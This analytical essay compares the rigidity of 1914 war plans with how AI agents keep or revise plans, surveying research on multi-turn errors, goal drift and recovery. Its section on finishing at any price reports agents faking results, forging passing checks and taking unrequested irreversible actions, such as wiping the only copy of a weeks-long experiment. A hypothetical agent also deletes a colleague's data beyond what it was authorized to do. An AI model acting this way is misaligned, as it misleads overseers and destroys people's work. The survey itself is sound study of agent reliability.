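In every crisis that ended peacefully, the armed forces could get ready and then wait, which is why SIOP-62 was less dangerous in the Berlin crisis than its inflexibility suggests. A rigid plan does most harm when preparing to carry it out also commits the army to an early attack, as in Germany in 1914, because leaders then have to make all their decisions before they know how the other side will respond.

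The ability to wait is not enough to prevent war, however. Israel could wait in 1967 but attacked anyway, because waiting was harmful and a surprise attack offered a large advantage. Leaders also have to use the time to negotiate. In 1913 and 1962 they had specific proposals to discuss, such as an Albanian state or the removal of the Jupiter missiles. In July 1914 the Austro-Hungarian government wanted to avoid such proposals, and it declared war on Serbia two weeks before its army was ready to attack.

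Six cases are too few to show how much each of these conditions matters, especially since nuclear weapons gave the leaders of 1961, 1962 and 2002 a reason for caution that nobody had in 1914. But Israel faced a similar choice again in 1973, under a different prime minister, Golda Meir. On the morning of 6 October, its intelligence service reported that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. The chief of staff, David Elazar, asked to strike first from the air. Meir refused because she thought the United States might not help Israel if it fired the first shot. Egypt and Syria attacked at about two in the afternoon.

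## Would a single planner with fast computers stay flexible?

An army that changes its plan faces two problems, replanning and displacement. Replanning takes time and labour, because the army has to work out a new plan and get it to everyone who will carry it out. Displacement means that soldiers, trains and supplies have already moved to where the old plan needed them, so the army has to bring them back or do without them. When Moltke told the Kaiser on 1 August 1914 that the army could not turn east, he was talking about replanning, since the plan had taken a year's work and nobody could redo it in an evening. When Conrad wanted B-Group in Galicia, its trains were already running towards Serbia, so he faced displacement as well.

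Faster computers make replanning easier, and so does having a single planner, which has no other offices to inform or persuade. But neither can bring back a train that has left, so how flexible such a planner is depends on how much has already moved when it wants to change course.

### A new timetable on 1 August

Suppose the German railway section had owned a machine that could write a complete military timetable in ten minutes. On the evening of 1 August it would have been very useful, because most of the army had not left its barracks. *Railroads During Mobilization-4*, an account of the German timetable, separates two movements. Mobilization transports took reservists, horses and equipment to their units. War transports then took the complete units to the frontier, and according to *Railroads During Mobilization-5* they began only on the evening of the fifth day, 6 August. (The same account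 gives 20,800 trains for the mobilization transports alone. Histories that give about 11,000 may be counting the other movement.)

Until 6 August most of the traffic would have been much the same for either front, since a reservist from Hanover reported to the same depot whether the war was with Russia or France. A few units had to leave early. Seven infantry brigades went to guard the border in Alsace-Lorraine, six went west of Aachen for the attack on Liège, and the 16th Division moved on Luxembourg until the Kaiser halted it with a telegram. So switching fronts would have disrupted little on 1 August, and still fairly little for another five days.

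Replanning was very slow. In the autumn of 1913 the railway section began recalculating the timetable for trains running at 40 kilometres an hour instead of 30. The new version was still not ready when war broke out most of a year later, even though the cars, tracks and destinations could all stay the same. A machine that did this work in minutes would have removed the difficulty that Moltke complained about most.

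According to HistoryNet, General von Staab, who later claimed that the army could have gone east, thought he could have moved a million men in ten days. The war transports were due to run for about ten days, from the evening of 6 August until the 15th, so Staab may have assumed that the trains would start on schedule and run in the other direction. His officers would then have had five days to write a timetable that normally took a year, which was probably too little time in 1914 but would be ample for a fast computer.

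Fast computers could have produced a timetable that used the eastern railways more fully, but they could not have added track. Trains could leave every twenty minutes on a double-track line, or 72 a day, and an army corps with all its supply columns filled about 140 trains. Even with a line to itself, a corps needed two days to depart. In practice, most corps got 20 trains a day and took a week. The planners of 1912 had expected an eastern deployment to overstrain the railways. Food, billets and unloading platforms were also already in place in the west.

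The machine also could not have answered Moltke's other objection, that France was mobilizing too. In *Erinnerungen* (1922), the papers his widow published, he says he demanded that France temporarily hand over the fortresses of Verdun and Toul as a guarantee, and that the others rejected this as a sign of distrust towards Britain. He wrote this after losing his command and had good reason to make his judgement look sound. But the demand is credible, because the day before, Berlin had told its ambassador in Paris to ask for the same two fortresses if France promised to stay neutral.

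The British offer turned out to be a misunderstanding, and the king's correction arrived late that evening. A staff with a fast planner could have switched to the east at six o'clock and back to the west at eleven with little loss. When replanning takes little effort, mistakes are easy to reverse, provided that nobody has acted on them yet.

Such a machine would have been more valuable before the crisis. Moltke dropped the eastern plan in 1913 partly so that his staff could concentrate on one deployment. With a machine that planned quickly, he could have kept a dozen plans, but he might not have wanted them, and the machine would have worked out only the options that someone asked for. Moltke recalls that the General Staff repeatedly considered a defensive war and always decided against it, because Germany would lose the chance to carry the war quickly into enemy territory.

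### Replanning software in the US military

The United States had a comparable transport problem after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, when it had to move troops and equipment from Europe to Saudi Arabia. Hedberg (2002) recounts that Ted Kral, a manager at the technology company BBN, proposed software to help plan the move. The software became DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool. According to the encyclopedia article *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool*, programmers produced a working prototype in eight weeks and delivered it to the US Transportation Command as the war began in January 1991.

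Victor Reis, who directed the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, said that DART repaid the agency's thirty years of investment in AI within a few months. The claim needs some caution because his agency had paid for the research. It also concerns money, not how soon the troops arrived. The United States announced in November 1990 that it would send a heavy armoured corps from Germany, and parts of it were still arriving in February, since the tanks had to cross the sea however quickly someone planned the voyage.

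*Scheduling the Operation Desert Storm Airlift* describes another program from the same war, ADANS, which scheduled aircraft, crews and support for more than 100 missions a day. A typical mission cost $280,000, stopped at seven or more airfields and took three days for the round trip, so about 300 missions were under way at any moment. If a commander had suddenly wanted to send the whole airlift somewhere else, the schedulers could have rewritten the next day's flights, but about 300 aircraft and their crews would still have been spread out along the old route.

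Planning software has become much faster since then. In July 2026, at an exercise in California, the Army tested COA-GPT, an experimental system that drafts courses of action for commanders. The aim is to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). The Thunderforge project applies language models and simulated wargames to larger questions, including how to divide resources across a theatre of war (Defense One, March 2025). All US combatant commands now have the Maven Smart System, and Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that the Pentagon is extending it from intelligence and operations to logistics and force readiness.

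The clearest measure of the labor saved comes from targeting. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that an Army corps using Maven did targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003. But choosing targets is mostly handling information, so this result may not carry over to moving a corps.

Fast drafting may also leave most of the planning process as slow as before. Breaking Defense (2026) describes an Air Force experiment in which AI tools generated courses of action. The service's framework counts this as one of 13 steps toward an executable plan. If each step took an hour and software made this one instant, the staff would still need 12 hours. None of the six tools in the experiment was ready for planning staffs to use.

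With these systems, replanning could plausibly become very fast, at least for problems that software can represent well. That would also help with displacement in one respect, because a staff that can prepare a plan in an hour rather than a year can keep its forces in a central position and choose their direction later. But once the forces leave that position, each day's movement commits them a little further.

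### Why a rational agent keeps to its plans

Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, argued that holding to a plan, which has so far looked like a failure to adapt, is often part of being rational. He and two AI researchers turned this idea into a design for an artificial agent, which *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) sets out in detail.

Thinking takes time, and the world may change while an agent is thinking. An agent that weighed every possible action at every moment would never finish. Plans solve this by narrowing what it has to think about. Once someone has decided to attend a meeting, she can stop asking whether to go and start working out how to get there. She can also ignore any option that would make her miss it. This saves effort only if her plan is stable, meaning that she does not reconsider it at every opportunity.

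In the design by Bratman and his colleagues, a filter throws out options that conflict with the agent's current plans. An override lets through options that meet conditions fixed in advance, such as a serious threat or an unusually good opportunity. The agent then weighs the new option against the old plan and may still keep the old plan. The override should trigger often enough that the agent doesn't keep following a plan it would drop if it stopped to think, but not so often that it wastes time reconsidering plans that were fine. Bratman and his colleagues also advise leaving plans incomplete, because details fixed far ahead are likely to be wrong. For example, an agent can decide to buy a book today and settle later how to pay for it.

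The German deployment plan of 1914 was nearly the opposite of this advice. The General Staff had settled the details down to the minute but had not agreed on any condition that would make it reconsider the choice of front.

Faster computers weaken the case for a filter. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani accepts that an agent with effectively unlimited computing power for its task doesn't need one, because it can deliberate afresh each time. But he thinks many plans are too open-ended for that. A computer can search through railway timetables because they have fixed rules and a clear measure of success. Whether France would have stayed neutral depended on what people in Paris and London decided next, and it is much less clear that more computing would have settled that question.

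Experimenters have measured how often an agent should reconsider its plans. Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built a simulated world for this purpose and described it in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990). A lone robot moves around a changing grid and earns points by filling holes. The experimenter can vary the world and the robot, including how the robot divides its time between thinking and acting.

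David Kinny and Michael Georgeff ran a simpler version in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991). Their robot only had to reach a hole before it vanished. They varied how fast the world changed, how long the robot took to make a plan, and how many steps it carried out before planning again. A bold robot finished each plan before making a new one, and a cautious robot planned again after every step. Kinny and Georgeff scored each robot by the share of available points it collected.

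The bold robots did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones spent time confirming plans that were still good. When holes came and went quickly, the bold robots wasted steps walking towards holes that had disappeared, and the cautious ones did better. The results also depended on how long planning took, since slow planning hurt the cautious robots most. Kinny and Georgeff then tried robots that reconsidered when particular events occurred, such as their target hole disappearing. This worked better than blind commitment, and it resembles the override that Bratman and his colleagues had proposed.

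Faster planning reduces the delay caused by reconsidering a plan. Suppose a hole is ten steps away, each step takes one unit of time and each plan takes four. The bold robot plans once and arrives after 14 units, while the cautious robot plans before each of the ten steps and arrives after 50. If a plan takes only a tenth of a unit, they arrive after 10.1 and 11 units, so checking the plan at every step delays the cautious robot by only 0.9 units.

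By that measure, a planner with fast computers should reconsider constantly, but a Tileworld robot that turns round loses only the steps it has walked. No other robot has arranged its work around the first one's route, and no opponent is watching for a change of direction. People's plans usually involve others. Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* treats plans as a way of organizing activity over time and between people, and they would still be needed for that even if thinking took no time. Supply officers who send bread to a station rely on the troops to go there, however quickly the commander can think of a better station.

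### When a stopping point is worth its price

A single planner could still choose a plan that it cannot stop. Suppose an attempt is worth 100 if it succeeds, −100 if it fails, and 0 if the planner calls it off. The planner can prepare the attempt in two ways. The fast version has no stopping point and succeeds with probability 0.60. The slower version has a point where the planner can still call off the attempt, but the delay reduces the probability of success to 0.55. In both versions, there is a probability *p* that news arrives during the preparations showing that the attempt must fail. The planner can act on that news only in the slower version.

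If no such news arrives, the fast version is worth 0.60 × 100 − 0.40 × 100 = 20. If the news does arrive, the planner has to go on and loses 100. The value of the fast version is therefore:

(1 − p) × 20 − p × 100 = 20 − 120p

Without bad news, the slower version is worth 0.55 × 100 − 0.45 × 100 = 10. With bad news the planner stops and gets 0:

(1 − p) × 10 + p × 0 = 10 − 10p

The two are equal when 110p = 10, or p = 1/11 (about 9 per cent). The stopping point is worth having when p is higher.

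| Probability of bad news | No stopping point | With a stopping point | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | No stopping point |
| 0.05 | 14 | 9.5 | No stopping point |
| 1/11 | 9.1 | 9.1 | Equal |
| 0.15 | 2 | 8.5 | Stopping point |
| 0.30 | −16 | 7 | Stopping point |

At a probability of 0.05, the planner does best without a stopping point. One time in twenty, it will then carry on with an attempt that it knows must fail. It is locked in because it accepted that risk for the sake of speed, not because it miscalculated or a department misled it.

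The result depends heavily on how much the delay lowers the chance of success. If the slower version succeeds with probability 0.50 instead of 0.55, its expected value is zero whatever *p* is. The planner must then choose between going ahead without a stopping point, which has a positive expected value if *p* is below 1/6, and not starting. Moltke faced something similar at Liège, where a pause for diplomacy would also have given the Belgians time to prepare.

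So far the planner could stop without loss, but often it cannot. Suppose it loses 50 by calling off the attempt, because forces are out of place or because others have seen the preparations. The slower version is now worth 10 − 60p, half the value of the fast one at every *p*. The planner should either go ahead without a stopping point or not make the attempt at all. The stopping point is therefore useless even though the loss from calling off the attempt is only half the loss from failure.

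Fast replanning, by contrast, favors leaving time for a pause, because a planner that stops may be able to do something better than give up. A fast computer helps most when the plan leaves that time. Suppose the planner can use the pause to turn its preparations into a different attempt worth 20. Even the slower version with only a 0.50 chance of success is then worth 20*p*, and it beats the fast version once *p* exceeds 1/7.

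The example also assumes that bad news is certain, but real news seldom is. Lichnowsky's telegram of 1 August was wrong, and a planner that stops for every false alarm abandons attempts worth making. False alarms therefore make the stopping point less valuable, though they would matter less to a planner that could check the news quickly.

### The gains from having no way back

Being unable to stop can be an advantage. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up some of its options. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, and an enemy who sees this may decide not to attack.

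Suppose a state wins 50 if its opponent backs down, loses 10 if it backs down itself, and loses 100 if they fight. As long as the state can retreat, its opponent expects it to do so and stands firm, which leaves the state with −10. If the state first makes retreat impossible, the opponent must back down or fight. If the opponent backs down with probability *q*, the state's expected result is 50*q* − 100(1 − *q*), which is better than −10 when *q* exceeds 0.6. The state then gains from having fewer options, but only because removing the option to retreat changes what the opponent does.

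Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) gives the American garrison in West Berlin as a real case. Its few thousand soldiers could not have held the city against the Soviet army. But Soviet leaders knew that if those soldiers died in an attack, the United States could hardly stay out of the war.

A planner with fast computers may need such devices more than a slow general staff does. If everyone knows it can redo its plans in minutes, its threats and promises are hard to believe, since it might drop them as soon as they become inconvenient. It could make them credible by deliberately raising its own displacement cost so that its plans are harder to change, for example by moving forces to a place from which they cannot easily return.

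A commitment deters an opponent only if the opponent learns of it in time and has not already made a commitment of its own. In 1914 the German staff kept the planned early attack on Liège secret, so it could not deter anyone.

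## Can an AI agent get stuck in its own plan?

Researchers have often watched agents built on language models carry on with plans that no longer made sense. Such agents should rarely have the replanning problem that Moltke described to the Kaiser, because a language model can write a new plan in seconds. Some of the agents were locked in, while others had faults that only look similar.

Suppose a company asks three AI agents to repair a program. The first blames the wrong file and keeps editing it after a test has shown that the error is elsewhere. The second finds the right file but abandons the repair halfway because a comment in the code complains about something else. The third repairs the program but deletes a colleague's data to make room for its tests, which goes beyond what the company authorized. Only the first agent could be locked into its plan. Making agents quicker to change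 course might help the first, but it would also make them drop more good plans, as the second did, and it would not protect the colleague's data.

An agent that keeps a bad plan is locked in only if it would choose differently given a free choice. Nobody could test this on Moltke, but it is fairly easy to test on a language model. A researcher can give a new copy of the model the same information without the history of the work. If the new copy chooses a better plan, the history was keeping the old copy on the bad one.

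### How a scaffold handles the plan

In some scaffolds, the model writes a fixed list of steps at the start and then carries them out in order. This takes little compute, and a person can check the list in advance, but if the third step reveals a mistake in the first, nothing prompts the model to reconsider. Other scaffolds let the model choose each action after it sees the result of the last one. ReAct, a widely used design of this kind, alternates short passages of reasoning with actions. Many scaffolds combine the two approaches, so that the model writes a plan and revises it when a step fails.

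Choosing one step at a time does not guarantee that an agent will recover from a mistake, even though it sounds more flexible. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) compares ways of choosing actions in simulated worlds with no randomness. Agents that picked whichever next step looked best rarely recovered from an early error, even when they kept several candidate sequences open. Agents that looked ahead and compared whole sequences recovered much more consistently.

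Four things can make an agent rigid. A written plan may stay in the model's instructions after it has gone out of date. The record of earlier steps can have a similar effect. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the scaffold sends it this record each time, and the model tends to carry on in the same manner because much of its training consisted of predicting how a text continues. An agent may also use a fixed sequence of tools, either because a programmer wrote it into the scaffold or out of habit. Finally, training may reward only finished tasks.

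*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how plans and records can preserve an early mistake. An agent that misreads a table column may store its results, which later steps reuse as if they were correct. As the work grows longer, agents increasingly patch the latest problem instead of checking their original assumptions.

### Early assumptions

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested whether models recover from assumptions they make too soon. They split 600 instructions, for tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems, into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. In one problem, Jay wants 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. He therefore gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting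 would say three hours, and would have to drop that answer to get the problem right.

Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores averaged 39 per cent lower when the model received the instruction in parts than when it saw the whole instruction at once. The models often answered too early, filled the gaps with guesses, and then relied too heavily on those answers. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, did no better than the others. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

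The experiment also included a fresh start. In one version, the model received all the pieces together as a list in a single message. In another, it went through the whole conversation and then received a final message repeating every piece. These are the average scores of two models on four of the tasks:

| What the model received | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| The original instruction | 93.0 | 86.8 |
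| All the pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece at a time | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece at a time, then all of them repeated | 76.6 | 66.5 |

GPT-4o had all the information both when it received the list and when it received the final reminder, but it scored about 14 points lower with the reminder. The main difference was the conversation that came before. This is close to lock-in, because the model gave better answers when it had no earlier attempts to build on.

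Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They blame a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than a lack of ability. This could explain the early answers, since nobody had told the models that more information was coming. It does less to explain why scores stayed low after the final message had repeated everything.

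Either way, training seems to reduce the fault. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes training a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to hold back its answer while information was still arriving. Its accuracy on split instructions rose from 44.7 to 71.7 per cent. All 15 models in the original experiment date from 2025 or earlier, so the 39 per cent drop may greatly overstate the problem in current models.

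### Errors that lead to more errors

Models can also become less accurate as a task goes on when they have no plan to choose. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and then named one word per turn. The model had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best in that test, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to make a mistake by the fifteenth turn.

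If a model gets each step right with a constant probability *p* and never corrects itself, it completes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. The number of steps it can complete with probability *s* is therefore:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that is 99 per cent accurate at each step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent, that rises to about 693 steps. These figures hold only if accuracy stays constant, but in the experiment it fell as the task went on.

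To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns. When they filled it with correct answers, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers they inserted, the further accuracy at turn 100 fell. They call this effect self-conditioning. Using a larger model did not fix it, and asking models to check their own answers helped only partly.

Reasoning did solve the problem in this test. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering stayed equally accurate at turn 100, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, may weaken its tendency to continue whatever text it sees. The scaffold also removed the model's reasoning from earlier turns, so it worked on each new turn more or less independently. Deleting the earlier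 turns also helped models that did not reason.

Keeping a running total is a different task from following split instructions, on which o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did poorly, so the results may not conflict. A model can do the next addition correctly without checking whether its earlier answers were right, but when it has guessed at a user's wishes, it has to notice the guess and withdraw it. Reasoning may therefore protect a model from copying its mistakes without always helping it give up an assumption.

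### Old goals and old holdings

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from the goal in its instructions. They put models in charge of a simulated investment fund with a goal such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. Clients and employees then sent messages pressing for higher profits. All four models drifted to some extent, though much less when their instructions stated the goal emphatically. An agent that gives in to such messages drops a good plan, which is the opposite of lock-in.

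Other runs tested whether agents could stop pursuing a temporary goal. The agent had to maximize profits until the fund reached a certain size, then return to cutting emissions and sell its high-emission shares. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after the switch. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually bought the right ones too, but it increasingly failed to sell its high-emission shares as the temporary phase grew longer. Nothing in the simulation prevented Haiku from selling them, unlike in 1914, when Conrad could not recall B-Group because its trains had left.

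Longer records seem to have mattered mainly because they gave the agents more examples of their own old behaviour to imitate. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a meaningless message of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the messages but replaced the agent's replies with random sentences, drift increased with the number of replies. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, so Arike and colleagues treat it only as suggestive.

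*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the only pressure came from messages, every model except the older GPT-4o mini kept almost perfectly to its goal for 30 steps. The researchers then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Several continued its drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned reliably to the assigned goal. Switching to a better model therefore does not reliably correct drift if the new model inherits the old agent's record.

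In the most direct test of lock-in, Menon and colleagues had an agent maximize profits for 15 steps, then edited its original instructions without warning to call for lower emissions. GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, while the version of Sonnet that reasons first usually switched. After the edit, the record showed an agent disobeying its instructions from the beginning. A model might reasonably have doubted which goal was current, so the test may exaggerate how rigid these models would be after an ordinary change of orders.

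### Replanning when conditions change

In real work, an agent may also have to discover that conditions have changed. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave agents three groups of tools for scheduling meetings, only one of which worked at any time. The group that worked changed without warning during a 90-turn session. The tool descriptions stayed the same, so an agent could learn of the change only when its calls failed.

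The first two columns of figures below compare sessions in which the same group kept working with sessions in which a group that had never worked before took over. The last two show how often agents left out the working group entirely after such a change, with and without an added instruction to reuse whatever had worked most recently and switch after a failure.

| Model | Turns completed, no change | Turns completed, new group | Working group left out | Left out, with the added instruction |
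|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 66% | 36% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 60% | 34% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% | 61% | 52% |

GPT-5.5 avoided getting stuck mainly by calling several groups in the same turn, which kept its work going but used many unnecessary calls. The other three models more often settled into one routine, and DeepSeek tended to stay with whichever group it had chosen early in the session. The added instruction resembles the override that Bratman and his colleagues proposed, a condition fixed in advance that makes an agent reconsider. This one sentence was enough for the two stronger models, so their persistence was an easily changed habit, but it barely helped the weaker two.

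*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested replanning in 307 household tasks. An agent asked to remove wrinkles from a suit might propose ironing it, and only then learn that there is no iron in the house. After discovering each constraint of this kind, it had to write a new plan. The best of ten models, GPT-5, succeeded in 67.75 per cent of tasks. Difficulty with changing plans seems to explain only a minority of its failures, since it found a plan that met every constraint in 89.58 per cent of tasks. About two-thirds of its failures were plans that met every constraint but fell short in other ways, for example because they were physically unworkable.

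Some models did keep returning to options already ruled out. On average across the ten models, about 18 per cent of tasks ended early because the agent proposed two plans in a row that broke known rules and revealed no new ones. Even this may be forgetfulness more than attachment to a plan, since the agents had dozens of rules to remember. *Flex-TravelPlanner* (2025) reports the opposite fault. When users added wishes to a travel plan midway, models often dropped existing requirements to satisfy new wishes of lower priority.

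### What long tasks show about recovery

The largest collection of evidence comes from Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. They gathered 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, operated computers or analysed biological data. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, counting only steps that were wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time. After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5 per cent of runs, and in 38.5 per cent they never noticed that anything had gone wrong.

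Mistakes also clustered. In software work, agents took a wrong step 3.0 per cent of the time after a correct step, but 40.4 per cent of the time after a wrong one. This resembles self-conditioning, but some of the clustering must have a simpler cause, because once an agent has broken a program, the next step is harder whatever is in its record.

Recovery depended heavily on feedback. Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76 per cent of cases but still solved the task 72 per cent of the time, because failing tests pointed them to the fault. Agents operating computers usually noticed their mistakes but recovered only 19 per cent of the time, because they had no comparable way to check a repair. The pattern appeared under all four scaffolds that Rahman and colleagues examined. The comparison does not cover scaffolds that fix the plan at the start, because all four let the model choose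 each command after seeing the result of the previous one.

A rough calculation shows how much recovery matters. If an agent makes its first mistake with probability *e* at each step, works for *n* steps, and recovers with probability *r*, its chance of success is:

(1 − e)ⁿ + [1 − (1 − e)ⁿ] × r

For software work, with *e* = 0.030, *n* = 28 and *r* = 0.72, the formula gives about an 84 per cent chance of success, although the agent has only a 43 per cent chance of making no mistakes. For computer use, with *e* = 0.053, *n* = 33 and *r* = 0.19, it gives 32 per cent. Matching the error rate of software work would raise this to 49 per cent, while matching its recovery rate would raise it to 77 per cent. The formula treats every run as average in length, and many failed runs have no single decisive mistake, so only the comparison deserves much weight.

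METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates that the length of tasks AI agents can complete has doubled every 89 days since 2024. An agent that made mistakes at 3 per cent of its steps and never recovered would have almost no chance of completing a task of several hundred steps. Current agents must therefore make far fewer mistakes than that, repair most of them, or both. But METR's tasks are mostly software work whose results a computer can check, which is where recovery is easiest. An agent whose plan depends on a guess about what a government or a rival company will do may not learn that the guess was wrong until it is too late to change course.

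Without such feedback, agents are poor at finding their own mistakes. When nothing visibly broke, the agents in Rahman and colleagues' collection noticed their first mistake only about one time in seven. Leading models did little better when they judged the runs as outsiders, and the best of six identified the first mistake in fewer than a third of the long runs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on such agents, discusses a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes, which are harder for them to correct unaided. If so, better models might get stuck less often but have more trouble getting unstuck.

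According to *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), models can often correct an error once someone tells them where it is. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to find mistakes and used it to choose among several attempts at the same task. This raised the success rate on a set of computer tasks from 81.8 to 90.2 per cent. The method works partly because the attempts are separate, so none inherits another's mistakes.

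### Finishing at any price

Training could make an agent persistent in a different way. Suppose the agent scores 1 if its work passes a final check and 0 otherwise. If its only plan has a 2 per cent chance of passing, continuing has an expected score of 0.02, while stopping to report the problem scores 0. If an honest report scored 0.1, stopping would be better whenever the chance of success was below 10 per cent. But even under the first rule, the agent has no reason to keep a bad plan when it has a better one. The rule encourages it to persist with the task, using whatever plan might pass the check. None of these experiments varied the reward in this way, so how strongly it affects real agents is uncertain.

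Some runs in Rahman and colleagues' collection look like this kind of persistence. Agents that could not solve a task sometimes invented results or forged a passing check. The researchers also found 65 unsafe actions that the task did not require, some of them in runs that counted as successes. Three-quarters were irreversible, and in 97 per cent the agent did not acknowledge any risk. One agent ran out of disk space while building a program and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. That agent had adapted quickly to an unexpected obstacle, and a more flexible planner could have done the same damage.

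## Would many copies of one AI behave like a bureaucracy?

Developers often divide a large task among several agents. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, one practical reason is that several instances can together handle more text than a language model can yet handle in one context. An AI system working on something the size of a mobilization would therefore probably be some kind of organization, with a division of labour and a way of passing work between agents.

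A plan can become rigid because its parts depend on one another physically, because acting quickly brings an advantage, because leaders have made promises, because knowledge is divided, because organizations have their own interests, or because of the decision-makers' psychology. Replacing every staff officer with a copy of one model would not add railway track or slow down an enemy, so the first two causes would remain, but it might remove some of the other four.

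### Why copies might avoid it

Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that human groups waste much of their effort because their members want different things. A group of copies with a common goal would avoid most of this waste, and digital minds might also share memories directly.

In January 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applied similar reasoning to companies in *What fully automated firms will look like*. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), he says people focus too much on how clever each model will be. He expects AI workers' larger advantage to come from being digital, because a firm can copy, merge and scale them very quickly.

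Several of the motives that made armies rigid before 1914 would have little effect on copies of an AI. French officers defended the doctrine of attack partly because it protected the regular army from budget cuts. A copy has no regiment or pension to protect, and it doesn't lose a career when it finishes its task and stops running.

Copying a model reproduces what it learned in training, but not what an instance has found out since. A scaffold can give a new instance the old one's whole record, but a thousand such records will not fit in its context. The instances therefore have to write summaries for each other, as people in an office do. In a June 2025 essay, Patel himself called continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from its work, "a huge bottleneck".

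### What a lead agent can change

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a working division of labour in which a lead agent plans how to answer the user's question and starts subagents, usually three to five, that search for different things at the same time. On Anthropic's own test, this system scored 90.2 per cent higher than a single agent. It also used nearly four times as much text as a single agent typically does, which accounts for much of the gain.

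The lead agent could not redirect subagents that were already at work. It had to wait for the whole group to finish, so one slow search could hold up everything. If the first subagent's results showed that the question rested on a mistake, the others would keep searching anyway. Conrad had the same trouble with B-Group in 1914, but his trains were a physical obstacle. The lead agent was limited by its scaffold, which Anthropic had kept simple because letting agents run independently makes it harder to combine their results and keep their information consistent. Once the subagents had reported, the lead agent could start new ones with a different plan, so a bad plan wasted one round of searching.

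Vague instructions caused more trouble. When the lead agent told its subagents to research the semiconductor shortage, one studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others both looked into supply chains in 2025. Anthropic reduced these problems by having the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format and clear limits. But more detailed instructions also settle more of the plan before anyone has seen the results.

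According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues (2025) annotated more than 1,600 records of such teams at work in seven software frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives shares based on just over 200 records: 42 per cent of failures came from how people had specified the task or the system, 37 per cent from agents working at cross purposes, and 21 per cent from poor checking. A vague specification can mislead a lone agent too, so these figures do not show that dividing the work caused most of the failures.

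*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) summarizes what appears to be an earlier version of the study, in which clearer roles and better coordination were not enough to solve the problem. Cemri and colleagues also doubted that better models would be enough, since even capable people can fail in a badly structured organization.

### When more agents make things worse

Whether a team helps depends largely on how much its members need each other's results. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) compares 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. Teams did much better than single agents on tasks that split into independent parts, and worse on tasks where each step depends on the last. A mobilization involves both kinds of work. Each depot can equip its reservists independently, but all the army corps' trains share the same railway lines.

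The full paper, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), also found limits to team size. Teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and worse with more. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, adding agents under a central coordinator helped little after the fifth.

A coordinator can catch mistakes before they reach the final result. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) offers a simple model of this. Suppose *n* agents each do one part of a task, each makes an error with probability *p*, and a single surviving error spoils the whole. If nobody checks the work, the chance of failure is:

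1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

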